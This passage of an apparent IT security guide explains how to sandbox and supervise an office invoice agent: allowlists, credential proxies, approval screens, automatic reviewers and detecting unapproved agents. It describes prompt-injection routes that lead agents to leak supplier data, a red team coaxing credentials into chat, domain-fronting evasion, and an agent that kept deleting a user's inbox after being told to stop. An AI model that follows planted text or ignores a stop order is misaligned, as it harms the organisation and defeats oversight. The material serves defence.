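An approved site may also accept data. Many supplier portals have a message box or let customers attach files to a dispute, so hidden text on one portal could lead the agent to send another supplier's prices to that portal. General file-hosting services are worse, because the agent can also upload data to an attacker's account.

An agent can use some allowlisted sites to send data to sites that aren't on the list. Ghosh gives the example of a public service that downloads code packages for programmers and fetches from whatever address appears in the package's name. The only remedy Ghosh offers is a smaller allowlist.

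Allowlists also go out of date, and the dangerous errors are those that cause no visible failure. If a supplier moves its portal, someone will complain that invoices have stopped arriving, but the entry for a supplier that has closed stays on the list unnoticed. If that supplier's domain then expires and a stranger buys it, the agent will still have permission to connect.

Shared hosting also weakens the allowlist. Large hosting companies serve many unrelated websites from the same IP addresses, so a firewall rule that allows one site's address may allow thousands of others. Allowing sites by name is more precise, but an attacker may be able to get around it with domain fronting. The agent connects using a permitted site's name, which the proxy can read, but the encrypted request is for a different site at the same hosting company. Some hosting companies reject such requests. Otherwise, the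 proxy can detect the mismatch only if it decrypts the traffic.

Even a perfect network allowlist doesn't stop an agent from revealing credentials in its replies. NVIDIA's red team found that when egress controls blocked a direct leak, it could often get credentials out through the chat window. The team gave the agent ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, pretended to discover that the errors involved passwords or keys, and persuaded the agent to display the credentials. Network rules can't prevent this, so the agent must not hold the secrets.

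### Separate identities, short-lived tokens and narrow permissions

The most common failure red-team members found was an agent that held individual employees' credentials and answered anyone on the internal network, so they often didn't need to break anything to use someone else's access. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person using it. A shared agent with its own account can be limited more strictly, to the permissions its job needs.

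The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, separate from any person's. If drafts appear at 2 a.m. under an account called "invoice agent", IT knows which software made them and can close that account without locking out the clerk. Turner reports that the NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to recognise agents, for example through identifying information in their requests. A supplier could then tell the office that its agent was misbehaving, but could also block all agents.

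A token is a credential that a system issues for a limited purpose, usually with an expiry time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists temporary credentials among the NCSC's recommendations, along with removing extra access as soon as a task ends. The invoice agent takes 72 minutes to handle an average of 12 invoices per portal, so an accounting token that expired after 90 minutes would cover a typical session. A thief who stole the token at the start would have 90 minutes to use it, compared with up to 2,160 hours for a password that the office changes every 90 days.

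Short-lived tokens have two weaknesses. First, a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new short-lived ones, may last for months, so storing it in the agent's environment cancels the benefit. NVIDIA's red team found refresh tokens stored this way, along with passwords in settings files and command histories. Second, a short lifetime doesn't limit what the agent can do before the token expires, so a 90-minute token that can release payments is more dangerous than a permanent password that can only create drafts.

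Developers often pass secrets to a program through environment variables, which are settings that the program reads from memory when it starts. This keeps the secrets out of files and works well when the organisation wrote all the code. But an agent that can run commands can print every variable with one command, so an attacker only has to get the agent to run it.

### One request through a credential proxy

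A credential proxy lets an agent use a secret without holding it. The invoice agent needs one at every pass through its loop, because the model provider accepts requests only with the office's API key. At about a dozen passes per invoice, that comes to some 3,600 requests a week. With a credential proxy on another machine, each one works as follows:

1. Before the job, IT gives the real key to the proxy and specifies the only address that may receive it. It also specifies the header, a labelled line at the start of a web request, that may contain it. The agent's virtual machine gets a placeholder, which is a string of random characters.
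2. The agent has just downloaded an invoice. The runtime sends the message list to the model provider with the placeholder in the header. The virtual machine has no other route out, so the request goes to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the destination against the allowlist, decrypts the request and finds the placeholder in the right header. It puts the real key in its place and sends the request on over its own encrypted connection.
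4. The provider accepts the key and returns the model's output. The proxy searches the reply for the real key, blanks it out if it appears, and passes the rest to the agent.

If hidden text leads the agent to send its "key" to an attacker, the attacker receives random characters that don't work anywhere else. The red team's chat window trick would produce the same string.

The agent can still use the key for anything the proxy permits. An attacker in control of the agent couldn't steal the key but could run up a large bill, so the office should also set a spending limit with the provider. The proxy also concentrates the risk because it holds every secret, so it should run apart from the agent, as Airlock's supervisor does. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises separating agents from their supporting infrastructure where possible.

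Supplier portals fit this scheme badly because a person signs in by typing a password into a form, and the portal then returns a session cookie to the browser. A proxy could replace a placeholder in the form and keep the cookie itself, but somebody would have to write and maintain those steps for 25 websites. A password tool or the sign-in handover is more practical, but both leave the cookie in the agent's browser. The agent's software should sign out of each portal before the desktop resets, because a copied cookie may otherwise keep working after the reset deletes the original.

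### Tracekit Box

In October 2026, Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs described Tracekit Box, an open-source system that combines these controls. It runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. Only a few channels connect the microVM to the host, and they carry commands, web connections and the files the agent changed. A proxy on the host handles the web connections, looks up domain names and inserts secrets as described above.

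Before a command starts or a connection opens, a separate program called the signer allows or refuses it and adds a digitally signed entry to a record. Anyone can later check the record for tampering. The agent can't reach the signer, and if the signer stops responding, the system refuses all commands and connections. If the agent tries to reach a site that isn't on the allowlist, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

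Ghosh ran 13 automated checks on real hardware, and all of them passed. The whole run took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image and starting the microVM. These six checks concern the network and secrets:

| Attempt from inside the microVM | Result |
|---|---|
| List the network devices | Only the one through which a computer talks to itself |
| Open a site that is not on the allowlist | The proxy held the request, nobody approved it, and it failed |
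| Install a package from an allowed site | Succeeded |
| Contact the cloud metadata service | The proxy refused |
| Send the placeholder to its approved address in the approved header | The server received the real secret |
| Send the placeholder in a different header | The proxy blocked the request |

Ghosh also tested the code that reads untrusted data by feeding it malformed input (fuzzing). This uncovered nine faults, six of them in the proxy, all since fixed. The most serious could have let the proxy send a real secret to another site while the record named only the approved one. A credential proxy processes hostile input, so an IT department that writes its own should expect similar faults.

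In a demonstration, Ghosh typed the commands by hand, and the system produced 102 signed entries covering 7 commands and 39 connections. The signer's standard rules allowed all 39 connections but flagged every one as suspicious, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a flag.

Ghosh wrote both the system and its tests, which are scripted and cover one typical case each. He reports no speed measurements and hasn't yet tested the system with a capable agent instructed to escape. In every run he reports, the signer shared a user account with the rest of the system, so another program under that account could have forged entries. The results show that the design can be built and that its main parts work together, but not that it resists a determined attacker.

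It also suits coding agents better than the invoice agent. It runs only Linux, returns work as changes to a project folder, and may refuse connections from Chromium-based browsers, such as Google Chrome, when they encrypt the site's name. The finance office can copy the design but would need a different product.

### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, runs an agent in a sandbox and checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy. Ali Golshan, a senior director of product at NVIDIA, says in IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?* that it lets an organisation "draw a deterministic line", meaning a fixed rule that the model's reasoning can't change, unlike an instruction in the prompt. NVIDIA has also introduced Sentry, an authentication tool that monitors agents' requests and responses.

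Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told IT Brew that OpenShell is a step in the right direction but not a complete solution. He expects it to create more work for IT departments. He advises them to let a team try agents in a controlled environment before anyone connects them to company-wide chat systems such as Teams or Slack. Once IT has seen how staff use the agents and what data they share, it can set suitable rules.

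The red team's own results support Bhatnagar. A runtime can block an unlisted website, but people have to decide which staff may talk to the agent and whether an accounting login may release payments. They also have to write the policy, and the runtime will enforce one that allows too much as reliably as a good one. These limits aren't a reason to avoid using OpenShell to isolate the agent and filter its traffic within a deployment.

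### Rules for the invoice agent

The approval record allows the invoice agent to reach 27 destinations: 25 portals, the accounting system and the model provider. If the desktop resets between portals, the proxy can allow only one portal per session, which leaves three destinations plus any other addresses the portal uses for signing in or downloading files. During the trial, IT can find these addresses in the proxy's list of refused connections and allow only those the download needs.

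| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine can connect only to the proxy, which runs on another machine and does all name lookups | Reverse shells, leaks through DNS, and access to other computers in the office | Faults in the proxy, and anything its rules allow |
| Each session can reach one portal, by exact name | Sending data to another supplier or to an attacker's website | That supplier, or someone who has taken over its portal, can receive whatever the agent can read |
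| The proxy refuses file uploads to portals and form submissions over 2 KB | Sending whole documents | A supplier's bank details fit easily within 2 KB |
| On the accounting system, the proxy allows only the invoice search and entry pages | Opening supplier records or payments, even if somebody widens the account's permissions by mistake | Wrong entries, and names shown in the supplier menu |
| On the model provider's service, the proxy allows only requests to the model and always inserts the office's own key | Uploading files to an attacker's account with the same provider | The provider receives every prompt and screenshot |
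| The agent has its own accounting identity, which can create drafts and search invoice numbers, with a token that lasts 90 minutes | Payments, changes to bank details, and long use of a stolen token | Bad drafts, until the clerk checks them |
| Each portal has a separate login for the agent, limited to viewing invoices where the portal allows it. The password stays outside the virtual machine | Theft of the password, and changes to the office's account with the supplier | Misuse of the cookie during the session |
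| The proxy refuses everything else without asking anyone, and each entry expires with the six-month approval | Hurried approvals and forgotten entries | Invoices from a portal that changes its address wait until IT updates the list |

The rules for the accounting system protect the most data. The agent must be able to reach the portal in any session, so data could leak there. What a hostile portal can collect depends on what the accounting login can display. If the login can open every supplier's record, limiting the session to one portal only determines who receives the data.

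The agent's closing message to the clerk doesn't pass through these rules. Hidden text could lead the model to add a link whose address contains a supplier's bank details. If the clerk clicked it, her own browser, which has ordinary internet access, would send those details to the linked site. The software that displays the messages should show them as plain text, without active links or images.

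An office that can't run a decrypting proxy can't limit uploads or access to individual pages. It also has to store the model provider's key on the agent's machine and give that key a low spending limit. It can still use a firewall outside the agent's machine to allow sites by name. The draft-only accounting login needs no special equipment, so even the smallest office should set it up before letting the agent open a portal.

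## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Even with the proxy and the draft-only login, the invoice agent could type 8,140 instead of 1,840 into a draft. To catch that, someone or something has to compare the draft with the invoice. The office therefore has to decide when the agent must wait for a person's approval.

### Three forms of supervision

According to Turner, the NCSC's August advice distinguishes three arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves an action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, a person watches the agent and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, the agent works without anyone reviewing it.

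One agent can work under all three forms of supervision. Nobody needs to review the invoice agent's page visits, someone in IT can watch for alerts while it runs, and the clerk can approve each draft before it reaches the ledger. The office should therefore choose a form of supervision for each type of action.

Watching an agent works only if the person can notice a mistake and stop it in time. That is realistic when the agent is slowly filling a folder with the wrong files, but not when it sends a payment with a single click. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

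### Who decides when the agent must ask

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners state that system designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval, and must not delegate that decision to the agent. An agent that has misunderstood its task or been misled by hidden text may not ask for approval when it should.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction worked only if the model followed it. A reliable pause has to come from software outside the model, such as a runtime that holds the request until a person approves it, or an accounting system that doesn't let the agent's account post entries.

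Some rules are hard to enforce with software. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules developers write in Claude Code's instruction file with the permission rules the product can enforce. By an automated count, permission rules could cover only 16.6% of the written ones, and human labeling suggested a lower share. A permission rule can block a command, a file or a website, but it can't inspect content, as "never commit secrets" requires. "Never enter an amount that differs from the PDF" also depends on content, so the office needs a person or a separate check to apply it.

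The agent may still ask for approval more often than the rules require. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

### Sorting actions into allow, ask and refuse

Once an organisation has sorted its agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, the agencies want a person to approve the high-impact ones in advance. Their examples of actions that need a checkpoint include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead, since an attacker would want to remove the evidence.

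*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that checks the refuse rules first, then the allow rules, and sends any other action to a person. If the allow rules came first, a broad one such as "may use the accounting system" could let a payment through before the gate reached the rule against it. The last step covers actions that nobody anticipated. At night, the invoice agent should leave such an action undone and move on.

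| Action by the invoice agent | Impact if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a listed portal, download an invoice, search invoice numbers | Low | There is usually nothing to undo | Allow |
| Save a draft invoice | Low until someone posts it | Yes, the clerk can delete it | Allow |
| Post a draft to the ledger | A wrong or duplicate payment | Easily, but only before the payment run | Ask: the clerk posts it herself |
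| Send a supplier a message through its portal | Disclosure of prices or bank details | No | Ask, and show the full text |
| Change a supplier's bank details or release a payment | Loss of money | Rarely | Refuse |

The office blocks the agent from changing bank details, rather than putting those changes under "ask", because the job doesn't require them and a busy or tired clerk might approve a plausible request.

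Approval rules can also be too broad or too specific. If every action in the accounting system needed approval, the clerk would have to approve harmless searches. With a separate rule for each page of 25 supplier portals, someone would have to rewrite rules whenever a supplier redesigned its site.

### What an approver needs to see

Classifying actions one at a time misses harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with supplier invoices. A user tells an agent to send the external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the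 problem.

The study tested how much information people need to catch such cases. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
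| Also the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the row above, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of rearranging those facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from a 19.7-point decrease in unsafe approvals to a 3.8-point increase. Where the violation depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media. They saw far more unsafe requests than an accounts clerk would, and people who rarely see such requests are likely to miss a larger share of them.

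Even so, the best screen is a good model for the clerk's check. It shows the original restriction word for word, the exact action from a trusted record, and the combined effect, and it lets the reviewer open the evidence for each statement. For an invoice, the screen should show the PDF beside the draft, along with the bank account already on file and any earlier invoice with the same number. It should take these from the accounting system and the download folder rather than from the agent, because a misled agent could write a reassuring summary. If the draft changes after the clerk has checked it, her approval should lapse.

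Many products tell users little about the action they are asked to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that ask "Allow this action?" with no context, which leaves users guessing. A longer prompt can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, where the command looks routine but the prompt doesn't show what the script does.

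### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests tend to start approving them without looking, which is called approval fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code originally asked before every command and file change. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

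These percentages don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests. But a user may reject a plan because she wants the work done differently, rather than because she thinks it is unsafe.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

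The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people, and those with longer sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic published the result to support a feature that replaces these prompts.

Users were more careful in Ting Yan's independent experiment, though they still approved many actions they hadn't asked for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were part of the task. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

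Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven that went beyond the task. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Those participants had far fewer prompts but allowed 46% of the seven, so this did not make people noticeably stricter. The session was short, averaging about 11 minutes, and involved no real money or messages. Some participants may also have been happy to accept the extra actions. For example, 88% of the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task.

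### Ways to ask less often

A sandbox can remove many permission prompts because the agent doesn't need approval for actions that stay inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduces a sandbox for Claude Code and reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure harm, and it comes from a software company using its own coding tool. An office agent that mostly works on outside websites may see a different reduction.

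Users often avoid prompts in ways that give them less protection. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost any program. Of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval that the user had switched on.

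A person can also approve a whole plan and let the agent carry it out. This fits a one-off job, but the invoice agent's plan would be the same every week, so the clerk couldn't use it to catch a wrong amount. Approving a plan also doesn't prevent a hostile page from diverting the agent halfway through.

Ting Yan's study supports the agencies' view that operators, rather than users, should set the rules. Users in the third group set their own rules in advance for four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of that overreach than the group asked to approve every action. Ting Yan recruited some of the third group after random assignment had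 ended, which weakens the comparison.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the products often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or control. An IT department that wants something in between may therefore have to build it from account permissions and network rules.

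### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, requests that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision on the rest and is set to block when in doubt. It then reconsiders whatever it flagged, reasoning step by step. If it blocks three requests in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

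The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer, and the contents of files and web pages, which might include hidden instructions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary requests by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
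| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after Anthropic improved the reviewer |

The 17% is the most relevant figure because those actions came from real work, but it represents only 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

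In the tester study, adding human approval to the reviewer would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and people refused only six that it had allowed. A careful specialist would probably catch more of the commands the reviewer misses, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

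Another objection is that the reviewer may share the first model's weaknesses. Both are language models, often from the same company, so they may misunderstand the same sentence in the same way. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that models used as judges can favour outputs like their own. Michael and Roesner add that attackers who adapt their methods can get past such reviewers.

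Withholding web pages and files from the reviewer protects it from hidden text, but then the invoice agent's reviewer can't tell whether 8,140 is the right amount, because it can't read the PDF. If the office lets the reviewer read the PDF, hidden text can reach it too, and it may misread the same smudged digit.

Ordinary software doesn't have this weakness. It can reject a draft whose lines don't add up to the total, whose invoice number already exists, or whose bank account differs from the one on file. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that follows data from file to file and makes no calls to a language model. It detected 107 of 120 violations in scripted tests and raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate cases. When it blocked suspicious actions, the number of attack runs in which unsafe actions went ahead fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model, and from 58 to 7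 for another. These results assume that the monitor has a complete record of the agent's actions. With incomplete records, its detection rate for violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%.

The agencies recommend that a second agent check new tasks against policy, that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones.

IT departments should also check which form of supervision is switched on. Claude Code began rolling out auto mode as the default on 14 August 2026 for most plans that individuals and small teams buy. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If an organisation approved the product because staff would confirm each command, a model may now be confirming them instead. Administrators can set the default centrally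 or turn auto mode off.

### Two approval schemes for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent asked for approval before every click, entry and download. If each invoice took 20 of these actions, 300 invoices a week would produce 6,000 prompts. At 5 seconds each, a person would spend about 8.3 hours a week answering them.

The clerk would lose much more than the 8.3 hours she spent answering prompts. A prompt would arrive every 18 seconds of the agent's running time, so she couldn't do other work in between. The agent would also wait for each answer, which would stretch its 30 hours to 38.3, close to the 40 hours she needs to enter the invoices herself.

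Five seconds is probably too short for a real decision. Ting Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt, and volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds with the simplest screen. The 6,000 prompts would take about 13 hours at 8 seconds each, or 27 hours at 16 seconds each.

If the clerk does one 30-second check before each ledger entry, she spends 2.5 hours a week on checks and can do them when it suits her. Volunteers needed 33 seconds with the best screen, which would bring her total to 2.8 hours.

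| Error | Prompt at each of 20 steps | One check before the ledger entry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an amount or a due date | Unlikely to catch it: the prompt shows the figure but not the PDF | Catches it if the clerk compares the two |
| It enters an invoice twice | Unlikely: each step looks normal | Catches it if the screen shows earlier entries with the same number |
| An invoice names a fraudster's bank account | Unlikely | Catches it if the screen shows the account on file |
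| It tries to change a supplier's record | May catch it, but the account refuses anyway | Comes too late, but the account refuses anyway |
| It sends another supplier's prices through a portal's message box | May catch it in time | Comes too late, so this action needs its own prompt |
| It skips an invoice | Misses it | Misses it: there is no draft to check |

The single check takes less work and catches more of the errors likely in this job. To find skipped invoices, the office can compare the number of invoices listed on each portal with the number of drafts.

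The clerk can still tire. In the trial, three of 300 drafts were wrong, so at that rate she would approve about 99 good drafts for every bad one. If she handles 60 drafts a day, she could split them into two sittings, since the testers in Anthropic's study did worst after 50 prompts. Her manager could also add five deliberately wrong drafts a week and count how many she catches. The accounting system must block payment of those drafts in case she misses one.

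## Finding unapproved agents and enforcing settings on staff devices

The invoice agent took 19 working days to approve. A colleague could have added a consumer agent to her browser in a few minutes, and it would have run with all her access and with no check on its entries before they reached the ledger. IT departments therefore have to look for agents nobody has reported and enforce the approved settings on the devices they manage.

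### How common unapproved use is

Published estimates run from 27% to 82%, largely because they measure different things.

The best-known British figure for shadow AI use, 71%, comes from an October 2025 survey reported in Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the NCSC cited it in a blog post on 7 September 2026. The figure covers consumer AI tools in general, so it presumably includes people who once pasted an email into a free chatbot.

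About 29% of employees used unsanctioned AI agents, according to a February 2026 Microsoft figure reported in TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* (2026).

In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of knowledge workers surveyed had used an AI tool without approval, and 24% did so regularly. Everyone in the sample had worked with AI in the previous three months, so the rate for a whole workforce would be lower. If 60% of an organisation's staff used AI and 52% of those had done so without approval, the overall share would be 31%. Okta's results ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States, but the smaller national samples probably had only about 50 workers each.

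Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports that four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, counting tools rather than people. If 96 people in an office use one approved agent and four others each use a different unapproved browser extension, 80% of the tools are unapproved but only 4% of the people use them. Reco also reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms, but doesn't make clear whether these are different products or separate installations.

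Other surveys ask managers and specialists about their organisations. In a survey by Optro, which sells risk and compliance software, 45% knew or suspected that agents often went live without formal approval, according to IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry*, so the figure includes guesses as well as direct knowledge. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises, counting a company with one such agent the same as a company with a thousand. At the low end, *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned.

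| Source | Sponsor and sample | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to businesses; 2,003 UK employees | Use of unapproved consumer AI tools at work (exact question not published) | 71% of employees |
| TechTarget, on Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report, February 2026 | Microsoft; TechTarget gives no sample or question | Use of unsanctioned AI agents | 29% of employees |
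| Okta, March 2026 | Okta, which sells identity software; 492 knowledge workers in seven countries | Whether they had ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security | 52% of workers who use AI |
| Reco, January to August 2026 | Reco, which sells security for agents; automatic records from 62 large enterprises | AI tools without IT oversight | 80% of tools |
| IT Brew, on Optro's survey, 2026 | Optro; IT Brew gives no sample size | Whether respondents know or suspect that agents often go live without formal approval | 45% of respondents |
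| Butler, July 2026 | Thomson Reuters; government professionals | Use of unsanctioned AI tools | 27% of professionals |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance; enterprises | Presence of unknown agents | 82% of enterprises |

Even surveys with the same question might not match, because "unapproved" depends on the employer. Richard Wainwright, an adviser at Okta, told Raconteur that ChatGPT could be unapproved at a firm that subscribes to Claude, or the other way round. Staff may not know whether the tools they use are approved. In Okta's survey, 57% of knowledge workers found their employer's AI policy unclear, hard to find or non-existent.

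Most of these sponsors sell something that a high figure makes more attractive. Still, the results together suggest that unapproved use is not rare. In Okta's survey, 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used. None of these figures can replace a department's own count.

### Where to look, and what each method misses

Installed software is the easiest place to start. Device management software lists the programs on each laptop, including any desktop agent with an ordinary installer. But many agents arrive as code packages or scripts in the user's own folder, and these may not appear on the list. Security software that records running programs can catch some of them. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Agent 365 would discover agents on Windows machines, starting with OpenClaw and later adding others such as GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code.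 A tool that recognises agents by name will miss any agent whose name has not been added to it.

**Browser extensions** need their own check because they don't count as installed programs. A managed browser reports each extension with its version and permissions. IT can begin with those that have permission to read and change data on every website. Password managers and ad blockers often have the same permission, so someone has to review the resulting shortlist. This check misses agents built into the browser and anything in a second browser that IT doesn't manage.

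**Account permissions** reveal agents that run outside managed devices. Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace let administrators list the outside apps that staff have allowed into their mail, files and calendars. Because the permission belongs to the work account, it appears on the list even if the employee gave it on her home computer. The list misses browser agents that click through her signed-in pages, because they don't request this permission. Other services, such as the accounting system, keep separate lists.

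**Network logs** show which laptops contact AI companies and how often. An invoice agent that makes 3,600 model requests a week would stand out in an accounts office. But if the agent works in a browser hosted by its supplier, the log shows only an employee visiting the supplier's website. Unless the proxy decrypts traffic, a personal account looks the same as a company account with the same supplier. A laptop on home Wi-Fi may not appear in the log.

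**Expense records** show subscriptions that staff have claimed back or charged to a company card. The records arrive weeks late and miss both free editions and subscriptions that people pay for themselves. This gap is large, since 80% of the employees who explained their unapproved use to Okta said using their own accounts was easier.

All five checks can miss an agent that a supplier adds to approved software the office already uses, because there may be no new program, extension, web address or bill. *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that such agents can act through access that has standing approval. In The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, Reco's chief executive, Ofer Klein, says that a first scan often finds AI in meeting tools, customer databases and support software. Optro (2026) surveyed more than 800 IT, security, audit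 and risk professionals and found that 56% of organisations used AI embedded in other companies' tools, often without employees recognising it as AI. IT has to find these features by reading release notes and checking each product's administration page, and should switch new AI features off by default wherever the supplier allows it.

Unapproved agents are harder still to find on personal devices. If a clerk forwards invoices to her own mailbox and runs an agent at home, the organisation sees only the forwarded messages. IT can require a managed device for access to work applications. This prevents her from signing in to the accounting system on her own computer, but she can still copy out what she can read at the office.

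Asking staff may be the most useful method for these cases. The NCSC advises organisations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, and to make staff feel able to discuss security openly. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". Staff are unlikely to tell IT about unapproved tools if a colleague who did so was disciplined.

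### Enforcing the approved settings

Device management software, such as Microsoft Intune, lets IT set rules centrally. An enrolled laptop fetches its settings over the internet and reports whether it complies with them. Staff shouldn't have administrator rights on these laptops, because an administrator can undo most of the settings.

An application allowlist makes the operating system refuse to start any program that IT hasn't listed. IT usually identifies programs by the publisher's digital signature or the file's fingerprint. Listed programs that run other people's code weaken this control. If the list includes Python, a common programming language, staff may be able to run any agent written in Python. IT can leave Python off the list for the finance office but not for a software team.

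Browser extension allowlists work the same way. They are probably the most valuable setting for an accounts office, where staff work mainly in a browser and few need more than two or three extensions.

Some agents also read a settings file from a folder that only an administrator can change, and give it priority over the user's own settings. Claude Code works this way, so IT can use the file to forbid commands, restrict tool servers or turn off automatic approval. The file has no effect on other agents, or on a hosted version of Claude Code that an employee opens through a website.

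Blocking personal accounts takes a different technique, because staff may reach their personal and company accounts at the same web address. The organisation's proxy labels each sign-in request with the permitted company account, and the service refuses any other account. Microsoft and Google support this, as do some AI suppliers for their business customers. The proxy must decrypt traffic, and laptops must use it away from the office too. Without this block, an employee can sign in to a free account on an approved website and send invoices to the supplier on terms the organisation has not reviewed.

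Few organisations enforce much of this automatically. Only 18% of those in Optro's survey automatically blocked unauthorised AI domains.

### A central register of agents

IT needs a list of approved agents to compare with the agents it discovers. TechTarget recommends a central registry in which every agent has an entry, with version control and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The invoice agent's entry could take its owner, version, account, machine, permissions and expiry date from the approval record.

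IT can then compare the two lists. An agent that appears in a scan but not in the register is unapproved. An agent in the register but not in any scan may have stopped working, moved to another machine, or belonged to a project that someone abandoned without closing its accounts. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that organisations had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. In the same research, 53% had an automated central inventory of agents, 18% kept an inventory by hand and 28.2% could see only some of their agents.

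A register doesn't stop anything unless other systems depend on it. The simplest way to connect them is to issue agent accounts only to registered agents and close each account on the date in its register entry. An agent that uses an employee's account would bypass this control, so IT still needs the scans.

Registers differ in what they cover. Optro found that 34% of organisations kept a formal inventory of AI models, but a single model can run hundreds of agents, and the agents hold the permissions.

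### The containment built into Windows

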